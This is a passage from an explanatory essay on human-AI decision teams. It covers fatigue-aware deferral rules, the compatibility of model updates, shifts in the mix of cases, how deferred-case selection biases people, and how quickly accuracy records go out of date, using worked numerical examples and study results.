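Suppose a person gets 90% of the first 50 cases in a session right and 70% of the next 50, while the machine gets 80% right throughout. Both average 80% over the session, so a rule based on averages provides no basis for choosing between them. But if the person takes the first 50 cases and the machine takes the rest, the team gets 85 right instead of 80.

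Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed FALCON, a rule that accounts for fatigue when dividing cases between a person and a machine. They simulated people who improve briefly while warming up and then get worse with every case they handle, but not with cases the machine handles. Sending the person an easy case therefore reduces their accuracy on a hard one later. FALCON assigns each case based on the case itself and how many the person has already handled in the session. The researchers trained it by trial and error on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images, with a reward for each correct decision and a penalty if the person's share of the work left a set range.

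Mou and colleagues don't assume that the decline has a particular shape. Their rule learns from the order of the cases and from whether the person was right on earlier deferred cases. One version combines this information using a network with a memory. Another uses a separate deferral rule for each position in the session.

| Study | Task | Best rule that ignores change | Rule that allows for it |
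|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Objects in photographs | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Colon tissue | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Emotions in photographs | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bone tissue from mice | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Mou and colleagues | Objects in photographs, person who declines sharply | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Mou and colleagues | Objects in photographs, two other people | 91.5% and 93.9% | 93.7% and 94.8% |

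The two studies use different measures. Zhang and colleagues average the team's accuracy over every possible division of the work, from all human to all machine, while Mou and colleagues report the accuracy of one learned division. Mou and colleagues compare their rule with only one rule that ignores change.

The people in both studies were mostly simulated. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with a decline taken from real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still did better than the other rules. Mou and colleagues based their three simulated people on real volunteers who had labelled photographs, then replayed the volunteers' actual answers. The gains were similar, but each volunteer had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain could have been chance. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the decline to make it easier to tell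 the rules apart, so the improvement (the AUC rose from 79% to 84%) may be larger than a hospital would see.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the person's recent accuracy, the team lost at most 0.36 percentage points on the photographs. Feedback helped more when the simulated person had an unexpected lapse. But the rule gets feedback only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired person, it gets no feedback to show when they have recovered.

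The two simulations also model fatigue differently. In Mou's, accuracy depends only on the position in the session, so giving people fewer cases doesn't keep them fresh. In Zhang's, it depends only on the number of cases handled, and resting has no effect until the next session. Real people's accuracy probably depends on both. The study behind Mou's X-ray simulation found that trainee radiologists partly recovered after a midday break. Neither team compared its rule with scheduled breaks, which would be much easier to introduce.

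Mou and colleagues point out that employers could use hourly records of correctness to monitor individual workers, and they want to restrict the records to deferral decisions. They also warn that a machine that takes over from tired people receives less human oversight.

Skills can also change over months, as they may have done among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. The usual remedy is to rely more on recent cases, but fewer cases make the estimate less certain. Suppose a person's error rate rose from 10% to 20% a hundred cases ago. Their last 1,000 cases would show an average rate of 11%, which hides the change. Their last 100 would show about 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. With only the last 20, the margin would be about 18 points.

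### Updated machines and unfamiliar cases

A machine can change overnight when its developer updates it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update that makes the machine more accurate can make the team less accurate, because users go on relying on what they learned about the old version.

Suppose an old machine is right on 900 out of 1,000 cases. Its users have learned to recognise the 100 cases it gets wrong and decide those themselves, getting 95 right, so the team scores 995. An update corrects 90 of the old errors but introduces 40 new ones among cases the machine used to get right. The machine's score rises to 950, but the users still decide the same 100 cases and accept the machine's answer on the other 900, of which it now gets 860 right. The team's score therefore falls from 995 to 955.

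Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In this example, the score is 860 ÷ 900, or about 96%. A score of 100% means the update introduces no new errors. They found that ordinary retraining doesn't reliably produce compatible updates, so they added a training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. The developer can raise the penalty to protect users' knowledge, but may have to give up some of the new version's accuracy.

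Compatibility matters less if users can relearn quickly. A developer could tell them which kinds of cases have changed, or teach them with selected examples, as Mozannar and colleagues did. In the example above, users who knew exactly where the new errors were could do better than before.

The mix of cases can change even when the person and the machine don't. If half of the cases in the 800/200 example become unusual, the machine's overall accuracy falls from 88% to 77.5% and the person's from 84% to 82.5%, although neither has become worse at either type. An organisation can recalculate these totals as soon as it notices the new mix, provided it recorded accuracy by type. Otherwise, it has to start collecting records again.

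Recalculation can't help with kinds of cases missing from the record, such as a new disease or images from an unfamiliar scanner. A hospital can send these cases to a person while it collects outcomes, but that person may not have seen one before either. Even on a familiar task, a system may need adjusting for a new setting. For example, researchers had to reset the threshold of Google's mammography AI for new screening sites.

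### When the rule changes the person's work

The original 800/200 calculation assumed that the person would remain 80% accurate on unusual cases after the rule took over the ordinary ones. But the person achieved that accuracy on a mixture of cases. A day of only unusual cases may be more tiring, and the person no longer sees ordinary ones for comparison.

Suppose the person's accuracy on the unusual cases falls to 55%. They now get 110 of the 200 right, and the machine still gets 760 of the 800 ordinary cases right, so the team's total falls from 920 to 870. The machine alone would get 880. Dividing the work helps only while the person is more than 60% accurate on the unusual cases, and the threshold is higher if their time has a cost. The old record can't show whether the person will stay above that threshold.

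There is some evidence that the selection of cases affects how people judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first examined which cases three deferral methods pass to people. In a task of spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. Machines tend to be less confident about a rare class because they have seen few examples of it.

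The researchers then asked 226 online participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The galaxies were smooth in 90%, 50% or 10% of the images, depending on the group. Participants didn't know the proportions and received no feedback.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
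| 50% | 72% | About 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | About 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.)

People did worse on whichever type of galaxy they saw more often. When both types are weighted equally, accuracy was 72% to 75% in all three groups, so people had not become much worse at telling the two types apart. They seem to have given the rarer answer too readily, which led to many errors because most of the images were of the other type.

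Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, like students who have just answered "C" five times in a row. In an exploratory analysis of the uneven groups, the longer the run before a participant switched answers, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. Airport screeners tend to make the opposite mistake, missing rare dangerous objects, so the direction of the effect may depend on what people expect. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare may behave differently from a volunteer who has no idea how many galaxies are smooth.

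The experiment also tested only the mix of answers. The researchers removed poor-quality and ambiguous images, so the results don't show what happens when every case is hard. But being sent selected cases can have benefits. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more capable and satisfied when working on cases a machine had deferred than on randomly chosen ones.

Telling people that the mix may be uneven takes almost no effort, though nobody has shown that it is enough. An organisation could also add ordinary cases to the person's work. If it added 200 to the 200 unusual ones and still used the machine's answers for the ordinary cases, it could use the person's answers to audit the machine. If the added cases restored the person's accuracy to 80%, the team would again get 920 right. But the 40 extra correct decisions would now take 400 human readings instead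 of 200, so the arrangement would be worthwhile only if a reading cost less than a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

The effect of a deferral rule is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) argues that the usual accuracy figures don't measure this. An organisation could measure the effect by switching the rule on and off on randomly chosen days and comparing the results, including how accurate people are on the same types of case. It would have to maintain two ways of working during the trial, and a trial of a few weeks would not reveal a slow loss of skill.

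### What a new model makes obsolete

AI developers now replace some models every few months, while it can take years to get a verified outcome, so old records may describe machines that nobody uses any more. METR's trials of software developers are weak evidence that such records can go out of date, since the estimated effect of AI went from a slowdown to an uncertain speed-up within a year.

How much of a record becomes obsolete depends on what it describes.

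| What the record describes | What a new model changes | How to renew the record |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases the machine gets wrong | Possibly everything | Run the new model on stored cases with verified outcomes |
| How accurate the person is alone | Nothing directly | Continue it, and allow for drift |
| The catch rate | Possibly a great deal, because new errors may be harder to notice | Plant errors, or check a random sample of the team's work |
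| Weaknesses in the task, such as a stop control that depends on the agent | Nothing, unless someone redesigns the task | Test the control before each release |

The machine's error record goes out of date the fastest, but it is often also the easiest to rebuild. A hospital that has kept 10,000 scans with verified outcomes can quickly test a new model on them, whereas a doctor would need months to read them all. The old cases therefore remain useful after the old model's answers are out of date. The hospital has to check that the developer did not train the new model on the same scans, and any gaps in the outcomes will affect the new test too.

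Problems of attention have lasted through much larger changes in technology. They appear in the vigilance studies of 1950, the gauge experiment of 1993 and the Tempe crash of 2018. The equipment was almost entirely different, but in each case a person had to keep watching it, and a better model doesn't remove that problem.

The rates are less durable, because a catch rate measured with last year's agent may not apply to this year's. Even the human part of a record can become obsolete if the new model changes the job. A programmer who was good at spotting mistakes in single lines of suggested code now has to judge several hours of an agent's work at once, and their old catch rate is weak evidence of how well they will do that.
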